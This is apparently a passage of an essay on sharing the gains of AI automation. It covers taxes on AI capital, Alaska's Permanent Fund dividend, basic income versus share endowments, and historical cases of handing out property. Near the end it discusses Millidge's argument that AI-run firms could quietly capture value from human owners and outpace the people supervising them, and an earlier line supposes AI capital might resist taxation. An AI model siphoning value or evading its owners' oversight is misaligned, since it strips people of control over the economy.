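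A tax on the returns from investment does give them a reason, and the effect builds up over time. Money that earns 5 per cent a year grows to 4.32 times its original value in 30 years. If the government takes 40 per cent of each year's return, the investor earns 3 per cent, and the money grows to only 2.43 times. An owner who spends it then can buy 44 per cent less. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax ordinary returns only when governments cannot raise enough by taxing consumption, perhaps because people evade those taxes. They make an exception for "rents", which are returns above what is needed to persuade someone to invest. A government can tax the value of bare land or a monopolist's excess profits heavily without discouraging anything useful, if it can identify them.

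By this reasoning the town's 40 per cent tax on profits is second best. But a consumption tax could make the residents' income depend on how much the owners chose to buy. Suppose each of the ten owners buys goods worth $1 million a year and reinvests the rest. To raise $40 million, the council would have to tax those purchases at 400 per cent. The owners could then cut everyone else's income by a tenth just by spending a tenth less. In theory the council would collect tax on the reinvested money when the owners or their heirs eventually spent it, but the residents would need an income in the meantime.

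Korinek and Lockwood show that in an economy without labour, a high enough consumption tax could make everyone's consumption as equal as the government liked. The owners would still keep the machines and decide what to build. This might satisfy someone concerned only with living standards, but a republican would want to know what else the owners could do with the machines.

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital to a growing tree that people can harvest. If they take too much now, the tree will be smaller in every later year. Let τ be the share of the capital that the government takes each year, and let β measure how much people value next year's well-being relative to this year's. In the simplest version of the model, a given percentage rise in consumption is always worth the same, and the tax rate affects lifetime well-being only through

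ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)².

The first part rises with the tax because people get a bigger share of whatever capital there is, but the second falls because less capital remains to grow. The total is highest when the tax rate τ equals 1 − β. If people value next year at 96 per cent of this year (β = 0.96), the best rate is 4 per cent.

Suppose AI capital worth $1 billion would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax. A 4 per cent tax collects $48 million in the first year, and the revenue then grows by about 15 per cent a year. A 20 per cent tax collects $240 million at first, but the capital shrinks by 4 per cent a year. By the tenth payment, the lower tax brings in more. The answer depends on the assumptions, however. With the same growth, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 per cent if they assume that people care less about extra income as they become richer, and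 so want more of it early.

This calculation assumes the AI grows and never resists. After 20 years, its capital would be about 17 times as large at 4 per cent, but slightly less than four times as large at 11 per cent. At the lower rate, people would be relying on a government to collect taxes from a far richer taxpayer that controlled most of the economy. People who wanted to stay in control might reasonably choose the higher rate and accept a smaller income later.

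### What Alaska has paid since 2016

Alaska has sent nearly every resident an equal yearly payment since 1982. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which voters created in 1976 to save part of the state's oil and mineral revenue. The first payments were $1,000 each. The state had planned to pay long-term residents more, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

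A formula in state law links the payment to the fund's income. As the Alaska Supreme Court explained in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the fund's managers take 21 per cent of its net income over the last five years and set aside half of that for dividends, which the state divides among everyone eligible. For more than three decades the legislature approved the amount set by the formula. In May 2016 it approved an estimated $1.362 billion, but in June Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of this, leaving $695.65 million. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but it met in July and did not vote on an override. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what the formula would have given them.

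State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment to the state's constitution allowed the legislature to set up automatic dividends that needed neither a yearly vote nor the governor's consent. The court disagreed because the constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for special purposes in advance, and the amendment exempted money going into the fund but not income coming out. Dividends therefore need an appropriation every year, and the governor can veto it. According to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto* (2017), the state's attorney general welcomed the clarity as the state tried to resolve its "fiscal crisis".

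Alaska's legislature has set the amount of the Permanent Fund dividend through budget negotiations since 2017 (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024). It chose $1,100 that year (Hughes, *PFD amount announced*, 2017). The dividend was $1,114 in 2021 (Juneau Empire, *Revenue Department announces 2021 PFD amount*, 2021) and nearly three times as much a year later. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) give the official figures for the last two years.

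| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $1,022 | None | Alaska Supreme Court |
| 2017 | $1,100 | None | Hughes |
| 2021 | $1,114 | None | Juneau Empire |
| 2022 | $3,284 | About $650 | Juneau Empire |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None | Juneau Empire |
| 2024 | $1,702 | One-off rebate | Petersburg Pilot |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None | Alaska Department of Revenue |
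| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 | Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division |

Adjusted for inflation, Alaska's $1,000 dividend in 2025 was the smallest in the state's history, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The governor had proposed about $3,900. The fund held $83 billion, but it also pays for between half and 60 per cent of the state's operations, so larger dividends leave less for the rest of the budget. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the 2025 payments, at $685.3 million, were the state's biggest expense after education and health, and that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

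The cuts to Alaska's dividend applied to everyone, without singling out critics, and followed open votes and a court case, so Alaskans who lost money had some reason to put it down to tough luck, as Pettit's test requires. Dividends have also been larger in election years, which suggests that voters have some control, if only every other year. But it would be hard to build an independent life on an income that may fall by 60 per cent in a year, as the dividend did between 2022 and 2023. Most Alaskans don't have to live on it. Fortune (2025) reports that some spend it on tires or a holiday, while for others it is a vital supplement. If it were their whole income, they might defend it much more fiercely, but they would also be much more vulnerable while they did so.

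Alaska's payments are not quite universal, either. Criminal convictions can make people ineligible. In September 2026 the state introduced a form for people whose convictions had later been dismissed or overturned to ask about missed dividends, but someone living on the payment might have had to wait years for the form.

### The limits of a constitutional guarantee

Lovett has argued for putting a basic income in the constitution, where a temporary majority could not easily abolish it. Alaska's experience offers some support for this. The state constitution protects the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which nobody can spend without a constitutional amendment, and the principal has grown very large. The dividends that the fund pays to residents have no such protection, and they have shrunk.

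De Wispelaere and Morales (2015), in *The stability of basic income*, agree that a basic income is especially vulnerable to later policy changes, but they warn its supporters not to rely on a constitution alone. They consider making it a right that courts with strong powers could enforce. The right would give people little protection if judges deferred to elected politicians on spending, but bolder judges would be taking over decisions that many people think belong to politicians.

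Judges in the town would quickly get into difficulty. Suppose its constitution promises every adult "an adequate income", and the council cuts the payment from $40,000 to $30,000 after a bad year. A cautious court would accept the council's word that $30,000 is adequate. A bolder court might order the council to pay $40,000, but it would then have to consider which taxes to raise or which services to cut, and the residents cannot vote the judges out. Writing the $40,000 figure into the constitution would spare the judges this choice, but if prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the payment would lose about half its value in 24 years.

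A formula would be better than either, because judges can check arithmetic without setting a budget. The formula would still have to define profits, residents and prices, and a determined council could change the payment a great deal by redefining one of them.

### Making the payment harder to stop

Defenders of a basic income can answer many of these worries by designing it carefully. Growiec and colleagues propose tying the payment to income from capital. If the town's constitution reserved 40 per cent of profits for the residents, their payments would shrink in bad years, but basing them on average profits over several years can soften the drop. Suppose profits are $100 million for four years and then fall to $50 million. A payment based on the last year alone would drop to $20,000. A payment based on the five-year average of $90 million would be $36,000, as long as the town had saved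 $16 million to make up the difference.

Alaska's formula already uses a five-year average, but that didn't help when politicians decided not to follow the formula. What happens if nobody acts matters at least as much. In Alaska the money stays where it is unless the legislature votes to pay it and the governor lets the vote stand. With a lock like the one the town could build into its payment system, payments would continue by default. An official who wanted to cut them would have to persuade others, while a governor of Alaska can block them by refusing to sign.

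Requiring that everyone receive the same amount mainly protects people from being singled out. A councillor who wants to punish one resident by cutting his payment has to cut her own and her supporters' payments too. This rule has protected Alaskans less well against cuts that affect everyone. The town's residents would probably be better protected against such cuts, since 99 per cent of them would live on the payment and few voters would be tempted to trade it for better schools or lower taxes. They could still vote to exclude recent arrivals.

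The town could also have an independent body, set up somewhat like a central bank, make the payments instead of the council. It would collect the money and pay it out by formula, with no authority to decide who deserved it. To avoid creating a new master, the town could have several such bodies. If four of them each paid a quarter of everyone's income, an official who gained control of one could threaten a resident with the loss of $10,000 instead of $40,000. This would work only if the four used separate software and sources of money, one of which could be a public investment fund.

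Paying in advance would be simpler still. If a resident receives her whole $40,000 on the first of January, she can ignore any threat to stop her payments until the following January, which gives her time to go to court, campaign or find somewhere else to live. Some people would spend the money too fast, so the town might let them choose monthly payments, though they would give up some of this security.

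### Free services in place of some of the cash

A government can also reduce what people need to buy. Advocates of universal basic services want things such as health care, education, transport and housing to be free to everyone. Bryan thinks a basic income would need such services alongside it. Recent basic income trials have often paid around $6,000 a year, which might cover an American household's groceries. Bryan thinks a payment large enough to meet every basic need is not politically achievable at present. If health care and education were free, a smaller payment would cover much more of what people still had to buy.

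Public services protect people from private sellers. If the town provided homes that would otherwise cost $15,000 a year and paid each adult $25,000 in cash, a private landlord could not raise the rent of anyone who lived in a public flat. But the council would be the landlord, and the official who allocated flats might expect deference from people who wanted a bigger one. Cash gives residents more freedom to leave. A resident who dislikes a shop can spend her cash at another, and if she leaves town she can take her savings with her but not her place at the local clinic.

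Some services are harder than others to use against a particular person. The council cannot switch off the street lights for one critic, and it would have trouble keeping her off a bus that requires no ticket. It could evict her from a flat much more easily. A cautious town might therefore provide open services such as transport free of charge, give public tenants a strong legal right to stay, and pay the rest in cash. This arrangement would still depend on taxing machines owned by ten other people.

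## Giving everyone capital of their own

A universal capital endowment would make the residents part-owners of those machines. Suppose the council divides 40 per cent of the firms' shares equally among the town's 1,000 adults. If investors expect a return of 5 per cent, firms that earn $100 million a year are worth $2 billion, so each adult's shares are worth $800,000. If the firms pay out all their profits, each adult receives $40,000 a year, the same as the basic income. Because the income is the same, the argument for the endowment has to be that people are safer with the shares than with the payment, or can do more with them.

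### From fifteen pounds to shares in AI companies

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine proposed giving everyone, rich or poor, £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. He argued that the earth had belonged to everybody until farming turned it into private property. In his view, farmers were entitled to the value of their improvements but owed the community rent for the ground, so the payments were "not charity but a right".

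Paine proposed to pay for the grants and pensions by taxing inheritances. He took an official estimate that England's property was worth £1,300 million and assumed that all of it was inherited about once every 30 years, or £43.3 million a year. Taking a tenth of what went to sons and daughters and an average of a fifth of what went to anyone else would raise £5.67 million a year. Of this, £4 million would fund pensions for 400,000 older people, £1.35 million would fund grants to 90,000 young adults, and the rest would go to disabled people under 50. Paine would therefore have spent nearly three times as much on pensions as on grants, though supporters of capital grants often claim him as their founder.

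The £15 had a separate purpose, which was to let young people support themselves. With £30 between them, a couple could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres. Like the owners of Harrington's farms, they could then feed themselves without needing any employer's approval. Paine also held that people owed society part of any wealth beyond what their own hands had produced, since nobody could get rich alone on an island. In a fully automated economy, people would produce almost nothing by hand, so this argument would apply to nearly all of the machines, although Paine asked for only a tenth of most estates.

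The American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott revived the idea in their 1999 book *The Stakeholder Society*. In *Redesigning Distribution* (Ackerman, Alstott and Van Parijs, 2003), they defend it against the basic income proposed by the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. Every citizen who had finished high school and kept clear of crime would receive $80,000 at 21, in four yearly instalments, to spend on anything. People without a diploma would get only the interest. For the first fifty years or so, a yearly tax of 2 per cent on personal wealth above $230,000 would fund the grants. On 1998 figures, the tax would have raised $406 billion from the richest fifth of Americans, and the grants would have cost $268 billion. Later, people who had done well would repay their grant with interest when they died.

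The grant's conditions give officials some power over a 20-year-old, because a criminal charge could delay her grant or make her lose it. But that power ends with the fourth instalment, whereas officials who can remove people from a basic income have power over them for life.

More recent proposals would give people shares instead of cash. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) uses the term "universal basic capital" for schemes that give people assets to live off, perhaps with limits on selling them. Gardels, in *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*, describes Sam Altman's proposal to tax large companies 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, payable in shares. Under a similar plan, which came out of a meeting with technology executives, companies would hand over 2 per cent a year, and every adult who votes would get an account that tracks the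 stock market and stays locked for at least 20 years. One drawback of the voting rule is that whoever keeps the electoral roll would help decide who owns capital.

A levy paid in shares would transfer ownership gradually. If the town's firms issued enough new shares each year to give residents 2.5 per cent of the enlarged total, the ten owners' stake would shrink by that proportion every year. After 20 years the residents would hold about 40 per cent, or about a third if the annual rate were 2 per cent. The firms would not have to pay any cash, but they might threaten to move away. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so that it would gain nothing by moving its headquarters.

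### Why a title might be safer than a payment

*Republicanism and Property-Owning Democracy* (White, 2016) gives a republican reason for spreading wealth, which is that owners have an income that does not depend on the discretion of an employer, a spouse or an official. A basic income already frees people from depending on employers and spouses, so shares would improve on it only if they gave people more protection from officials.

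Income from shares would probably be harder for the council to cut than a basic income. The council can reduce a basic income just by lowering a tax, and in Alaska a governor halved the state's dividend to residents with a veto. To stop a resident's income from shares, the council would have to take her property, and courts in most democracies would make it pay compensation.

When Britain cut its Child Trust Fund, children kept the money they already owned but lost the payments the state had promised them. The government had opened an account for every child born from September 2002, usually with £250 or £500 in it, and promised to add more when the child turned seven. A new government, under pressure to save money, cancelled the later payments to these children and closed the scheme to those born after the start of 2011. It left alone the money already in the accounts, which their owners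 can collect at 18.

Ordinary shares would also give the ten owners a reason to side with the residents. The owners hold the same kind of property under the same laws, so a council that confiscated a critic's shares would alarm them too. They would have less reason to object if the council cut a basic income, since the cut might lower their taxes.

Shares also make it easier to leave. A resident on a basic income who moves away has to find another town willing to support her, but a shareholder can keep receiving her dividends wherever she lives. Millions of people already own shares in foreign companies. Trammell and Ho add that the dividends also continue if the company moves, which is hard to ensure with a tax.

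One objection to giving people shares is that they could buy them out of a basic income. Trammell and Ho give three possible answers. People used to living on wages may save too little, concentrated ownership may endanger everyone and not just those who failed to save, and the state may be able to buy shares more cheaply in bulk. Buying shares would also be slow. A resident of the town who saved a tenth of her $40,000 every year, at a 5 per cent return, would need 49 years to build up $800,000, and the council would have to keep paying her throughout.

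### Plans that need a lump sum

Ackerman and Alstott object to a basic income mainly because it stops people from making large plans. They suppose that a grant of $80,000 would buy a young adult an income of $400 a month for life. Anyone who prefers the income can use the grant to buy it. Someone on a basic income cannot turn it into a lump sum, because its supporters usually forbid people to borrow against it. A 21-year-old who needs $20,000 for a course in car repair therefore has to save every payment for more than four years or go to a loan shark. They call a basic income "a fancy name for a restraint on alienation", the legal term for a rule that stops owners from selling.

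This example would not work under full automation, because nobody would hire the mechanic. In another chapter of *Redesigning Distribution*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright treats a capital grant mainly as a way to start a small business and so escape having a boss. He thinks a basic income would do more to change the balance of power between workers and owners, because people could live on it directly. In the town, few small businesses could compete with the AI-run firms, so the grant would lose most of the value Wright sees in it.

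Capital would still have some uses. One resident might pay for an operation, and another might hire robots for a year and open a restaurant that she doesn't expect to make money. Housing is probably the most important use, because a landlord can take back much of a basic income by raising the rent. Suppose a resident pays $15,000 a year for a flat that would cost $200,000 to buy. If she sells a quarter of her shares to buy it, she gives up $10,000 a year in dividends and saves $15,000 in rent, less the cost of repairs. No landlord can then raise her rent or pry into her life. A basic income of the same size would not let her do this unless she could borrow.

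### People who lose their capital

The political theorist Stuart White compares the two policies in the same book by asking what happens to people who waste their grant. In his example, Rosa receives hers at 18, moves to an exciting city and within weeks has lost most of it in a casino. The only person who will employ her is Brian, a dubious night-club owner. He knows she is desperate, so he pays her very little and interferes in her life outside work. White thinks Brian exploits and dominates her even though her own choices made her poor. She may not be entirely to blame, since people from families without wealth have had less chance to learn how to manage it.

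Ackerman and Alstott think the state should keep such people from starving but owes them nothing more. They write of someone who gambles her grant away, "If she wants more out of life, let her work for it." This answer already looks harsh when the work on offer is Brian's. It fails under full automation, because Rosa could not earn wages to start again and would depend for the rest of her life on whoever was willing to feed her.

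White considers teaching people to manage money. Some American schemes match the savings of people on low incomes, for example by adding $2 to every $1 saved, and require them to attend classes. In one survey, 85 per cent of participants said the classes had helped them save more. But even sensible people sometimes make ruinous decisions. White therefore accepts some restrictions, using a test from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin under which a restriction is justified if people thinking soberly about their own weaknesses would agree to it as a kind of insurance.

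White doubts that such people would choose either policy alone. They would want some capital for important plans and some income for emergencies, such as a divorce or the loss of a job. He illustrates this with a scheme that gives people £30,000 to spend only on approved purposes such as education, training or a new business. They could also take up to £20,000 as income over a working life, with a limit of £8,000 a year. White (2015), in *Basic Capital in the Egalitarian Toolkit?*, examines what a capital grant adds to a basic income, and White (2025), in *The Wealth of Freedom*, still argues for both.

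In setting his 2003 figures, White assumed that people have jobs. At £8,000 a year, £20,000 lasts two and a half years, which may be enough to get over a divorce but not to support someone who will never earn again. White also points out that restricting the grant to approved purposes protects people only from foolish spending. Someone may still pay for training in a skill that unforeseeably becomes obsolete. Automation would do that to many careful people at once, so the part of the grant that provides a lasting income would have to be much larger than the rest.

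### Three attempts to hand out property

Russia gave its citizens a claim on state industry in a single programme. From October 1992 every citizen, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and about 144 million people did. They could use it to bid for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it for cash. Prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, which destroyed most people's savings, and in the spring of 1993 a voucher sold for less than ten dollars. Many people sold theirs, and millions of others put theirs into funds that later disappeared or paid them almost nothing. When the programme ended in mid-1994, managers and workers held most of the shares in the typical privatised firm, and managers often went on to buy the workers out.

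The vouchers only partly explain why a few men came to own so much of Russia. In 1995 the government let favoured banks acquire large stakes in oil and metals companies in return for loans. One bank got 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for $159 million. A ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented these deals.

In the United States, the Dawes Act of 1887 broke up reservations that Native American tribes held in common. A head of family typically received 160 acres and a single adult 80. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it. It opened the remaining land to settlers. Between 1887 and 1934, when Congress ended the policy, Native American land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million.

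Individual owners lost about 27 million of those acres, roughly two-thirds of what they had received. A 1906 law let officials lift the ban on early sales for any owner they judged competent. Many of these owners then sold their land to pay debts, or lost it because they could not pay property tax. This is the strongest evidence that people without other means will sell an asset if they can.

But tribes lost a much larger area, some 60 million acres, as "surplus" before any individual had a plot to sell. They had held this land under treaties, and in 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could override those treaties. Legal title gave very little protection to people who had little political power and were mostly not yet citizens. The ten owners' interest in property law might not help the town's residents either, if the owners themselves stood to gain from breaking it.

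Plots still in trust in 1934 stayed there indefinitely, and this caused a different problem. Because the owners could not easily sell, each plot passed to more and more heirs. In a case that the Supreme Court decided in 1987, one plot of 40 acres had 439 owners. It earned $1,080 a year, and a third of the owners received less than five cents each. The government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it.

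The Alaska Native corporations, which are separate from the Alaska Permanent Fund, have a better record. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to regional and village corporations. Roughly 80,000 people became shareholders, usually with 100 shares each in a regional corporation. They could leave the shares to their heirs but could not sell them until 1991. As that date approached, many feared that outsiders would gain the land by buying the corporations. Congress changed the law in early 1988 so that the ban continues until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The regional corporations' shareholders have kept the ban, and the land is still Native-owned.

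The ban has had drawbacks. Shareholders in a badly run corporation could not sell and invest elsewhere, and one regional corporation, Bering Straits, went bankrupt in 1986. Children born after the law passed received nothing unless they inherited shares or the existing shareholders voted to issue new ones, as some corporations have since done. Dividends also differ greatly between corporations, so people with the same number of shares can have very different incomes.

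### Shares that nobody can sell

Growiec and colleagues think an endowment would stop reducing inequality if people could sell their holdings or build up large ones. After the shares are divided, the town's owners still receive $60.4 million a year between them, enough to buy out 75 residents every year at the full price of $800,000 each.

Residents could lose their capital without anyone cheating them. One who sold hers, spent $80,000 a year and kept the rest invested at 5 per cent would live twice as well as her neighbours for about 14 years, after which she and her children would have nothing. Another might sell because of a gambling habit or a sick parent, with the same result. Taxes that keep spreading wealth could repair some of this in each generation, but they would have to be permanent, and the owners would have strong reasons to oppose them.

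If the town bans sales instead, the resident receives $40,000 a year from her shares but can no longer sell them or borrow against them to buy her flat. She also depends on whoever decides who may inherit the shares, whether prisoners keep them and what happens when a holder moves away. If an official may grant exceptions for good reasons, residents who need money have to please him, as Native American landowners had to satisfy the officials who judged their competence.

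A ban on sales also weakens the argument about allies. It makes the residents' shares a legally different kind of property from the ten owners' shares, so the council could change the terms of the residents' shares, or cut the dividends on them, without affecting anyone else's. The owners would then have little reason to object, and might gain from the change.

Shares would still differ from a basic income in some ways. The money would come straight from the firms, so no council would have to approve it every year. If the resident went to court, a judge would only have to decide whether she owned the shares, which is much easier than deciding what income is adequate. Companies routinely pay dividends to people who live elsewhere, while few towns would want to send a basic income to people who had left. Shares can also carry votes in the firms. Apart from the votes, a town could give a basic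 income most of these features by writing a formula into its constitution and making payment automatic, and an income protected this well could easily be safer than badly protected shares.

The town could follow White's idea of combining capital and income by letting each resident sell up to a quarter of her shares and locking up the rest. She could then raise $200,000 for a flat or a restaurant, and would still have $30,000 a year if she lost it all through bad luck or foolishness. The economist John Roemer proposed another compromise in 1994, in which citizens would receive coupons to exchange for shares in companies. They could switch between companies but could not turn their holdings into cash. This would let them get out of a badly run firm, which Alaska Native shareholders could not do, and would prevent rich people from buying them out.

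It also matters who can lift the ban. In Alaska the shareholders of each corporation decide, so they are much like Pettit's drinker, who can get her key back. Under the Dawes Act, officials decided, and they treated the owners as wards. The Alaskan rule is clearly better on republican grounds, although a shareholder who needs money and loses the vote still cannot sell.

### Children's accounts and what people would need to live on

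The largest new scheme of this kind is the United States' investment accounts for children, officially called Trump accounts, which a law created in July 2025. The government deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and generally nobody can withdraw it before the year the child turns 18. From then on the holder can sell, with tax penalties for some uses, so the accounts offer little protection against what happened to Rosa.

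They are also very small. The table below shows the yearly income from holdings of different sizes if investments earn 5 per cent a year above inflation and the owner spends only the return.

| Holding | Value | Yearly income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US child's account at 18, government deposit only | $2,400 | $120 |
| Ackerman and Alstott's grant | $80,000 | $4,000 |
| US child's account at 18, with $5,000 a year from the family | $143,000 | $7,150 |
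| Equal share of 40 per cent of the town's firms | $800,000 | $40,000 |

Ackerman and Alstott's figure dates from 1999 and would be nearly twice as large in today's money, but it would still be far too little to live on. The accounts may widen the gap between rich and poor families, because a child whose parents contribute the maximum every year ends up with about 60 times as much as one whose parents contribute nothing.

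Gardels suggests continuing the deposits after 2028 with a levy of 1 per cent a year on the market value of the biggest technology companies. If those companies were worth $20 trillion, the levy would raise $200 billion a year, or about $55,600 for each of the roughly 3.6 million children born each year. By 18, each child would have about $134,000, which would yield $6,700 a year. Yielding $40,000 a year would take a deposit of about $332,000 at birth. That would cost the government $1.2 trillion a year, compared with the $3.6 billion it spends on deposits of $1,000.

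Children have 18 years for their money to grow, but adults would need the full amount immediately. At a 5 per cent return, each adult would need $800,000 to live on $40,000 a year. Giving that much to about 270 million American adults would take $216 trillion, more than everything American households owned in 2025, including their homes. Even dividing all that wealth equally would therefore not be enough. It would become possible only if automation made capital much more plentiful or more profitable. At a 10 per cent return, for example, each adult would need only $400,000.

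People could start building up holdings while they still earn wages. Gardels points to Australia, where employers must pay into an investment account for each worker and the accounts are now worth more in total than the country produces in a year. Australians have done this without taking shares from anyone, because they have had wages to save from. A country that began after wages had disappeared would have to get the shares from their existing owners.

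## What owning shares lets people control

A shareholder owns part of a company's profits, but somebody else may decide what the company does, including whether it pays those profits out. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals for sharing the gains from automation by how much control over capital each gives ordinary people, from least to most:

| Arrangement | What citizens control |
| --- | --- |
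| Philanthropy | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate the firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their government also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal capital endowment | They vote as shareholders themselves |
| Endowment with switch-off devices | They can also redirect, stop or even destroy particular machines |

Rich owners might keep up their philanthropy out of kindness, but also because each wants the other owners' cooperation and would lose it by stopping. The ten owners in the hypothetical town could have such an understanding, but a quarrel or a new deal among them could end it. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on such an understanding.

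They add that control has several dimensions. A public fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than shares held by individuals would, and some shares carry no votes. They still think either a fund or an endowment "unambiguously confers more control" than a basic income.

Trammell and Ho offer three reasons for giving people capital rather than cash to buy it. The danger of concentrated ownership bears most directly on control, since the richest might be able to build self-replicating drones. Trammell and Ho compare widespread capital ownership to widespread gun ownership, which the American founders thought protected the owners' neighbours too. The state could also buy stakes in private companies that turn small savers away.

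### Outvoted at the annual meeting

If the town divides 40 per cent of the firms' shares equally among its 1,000 adults, each gets 0.04 per cent of the votes. The 990 residents together hold 39.6 per cent. The ten original owners, who keep 60 per cent and also receive equal portions of the rest, hold 60.4 per cent and can choose every director if they agree. In council elections, the residents outnumber the owners 99 to one. Shares add to the residents' control, as the ranking implies, but only because residents can still vote for the council. They would probably lose control if they accepted shares in exchange for a weaker council.

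The majority can also divert money from dividends to themselves. Suppose the ten set up their own private company, and the town's firms sell it robot time for $20 million a year less than it is worth. The firms' profits fall from $100 million to $80 million, and each resident's dividend falls from $40,000 to $32,000. The ten lose $12.08 million in dividends but gain the $20 million through their company. Economists call this tunnelling. Company law in most rich countries restricts it, but someone has to discover and prove it.

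Some rules let a minority block decisions. A British company needs three quarters of the votes cast to change its constitution, so under that rule 504 residents could stop a change that all ten owners wanted. Trammell and Ho suggest that new forms of ownership could also give small shareholders a veto over some company policies. A veto would help residents keep what they had, but it would not let them choose what the machines produced.

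Companies can also sell shares that carry almost no power. Anthropic (2026) announced in November that investors bought 1.127 billion of its shares at $83 each when it went public. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that shares of this class can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the votes, however many exist. The seven founders jointly control a single share that pays nothing but carries the other 50.1 per cent. A trust holds another share that lets it choose most of the directors. The company warned in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

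There may be good reasons for such an arrangement. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic has a duty to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, and shareholders with a majority might press it to put profit first. Investors can also do well without control. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that American technology companies that listed with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. But residents who received only shares like these would gain an income without any say in how the company is run. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies going public in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

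Even if all shares carried full voting rights and the ten owners gave up their majority, shareholders might still have little control over managers. Suppose the shares were split equally among the 1,000 adults. A better manager who raised profits by 1 per cent would be worth $1,000 a year to each of them. But one vote in a thousand rarely decides the choice of manager, so each shareholder has reason to leave others to check the accounts. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the result in 1932, when many large American companies had thousands of owners who hardly controlled the managers. Residents without jobs would at least have time to read the accounts. They could also pool their votes in a fund, though they would then have to monitor the fund's managers.

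### How the owners of everything could lose their hold on it

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that people would probably lose control of the economy even if they began the age of automation owning all the capital and everyone respected the law. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocrats who owned most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution. The new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats were very well placed to keep their power, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players.

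This happened partly because capital changed form. Factories earned more than farmland and were much easier to multiply, so industrialists who started with little overtook families whose wealth was in land. Homeowners may fall behind in the same way. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy.

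An investor can try to avoid this by buying an index fund, which holds shares in many companies. Millidge replies that such funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new ones. Private investors valued Anthropic, for example, at $965 billion in May 2026, six months before the public could buy its shares. Savers could own a little of it indirectly through shares in Amazon or Google, which had invested in it, but that is a much weaker claim. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

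Opening private markets to everyone would help only partly. In the model in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2025), new firms take profits from the owners of old ones, and a few of the new firms make nearly all the gains. Founders cannot sell their whole firm, and each investment fund can buy into only some of the new firms, so an investor may miss the ones that take profits from the firms she already owns. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents, gives an example of how much ordinary households could lose. If a leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves these households' share of it, they consume 25 per cent less.

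Millidge also thinks human owners would gradually lose value to AI systems that trade on their own account. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant nearly all of the surplus, but he had no idea what a factory there would earn, so an industrialist who rented the land kept most of the gain. Similarly, an AI-run firm might rent computers from their human owners for $1 million, earn $1.3 million with them, and buy its own computers with the difference. Shareholders would struggle to stop this, because managers already know far more about a company than its investors do, and AI managers would be faster and probably cleverer than the people supervising them.

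Even a small leak adds up. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share of the economy in each round of investment, after n rounds they have

s × 0.99ⁿ,

where s is the share they started with. It halves in about 69 rounds, so the residents' 40 per cent would become 20, and after another 69 rounds it would be 10. Millidge suspects that established owners actually capture less than half of new value. If their share halved every round, ten rounds would leave them with about a thousandth of it. Faster growth would also make the rounds shorter.

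Dilution already happens without any AI owners. HumbleDollar, a personal finance site, cites an estimate by Robert Arnott and William Bernstein that existing shareholders have historically lost about two percentage points of growth a year to new shares and new companies. At that rate, an investor's fraction of total profits halves in about 35 years. Her income can still grow, for example by 3 per cent a year in an economy growing at 5 per cent. Millidge likewise expects people to live better than they do now while their power declines. But higher incomes would not protect the residents if newcomers with a growing majority could vote to stop the dividends.

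### Who would gain if ordinary shareholders lost

One reader of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that few such families remain. Both could be right, since a noble family can keep its fortune even when nobles as a class lose control of the country. The question for the residents is whether they would, like some of those heirs, keep an income that nobody could take away.

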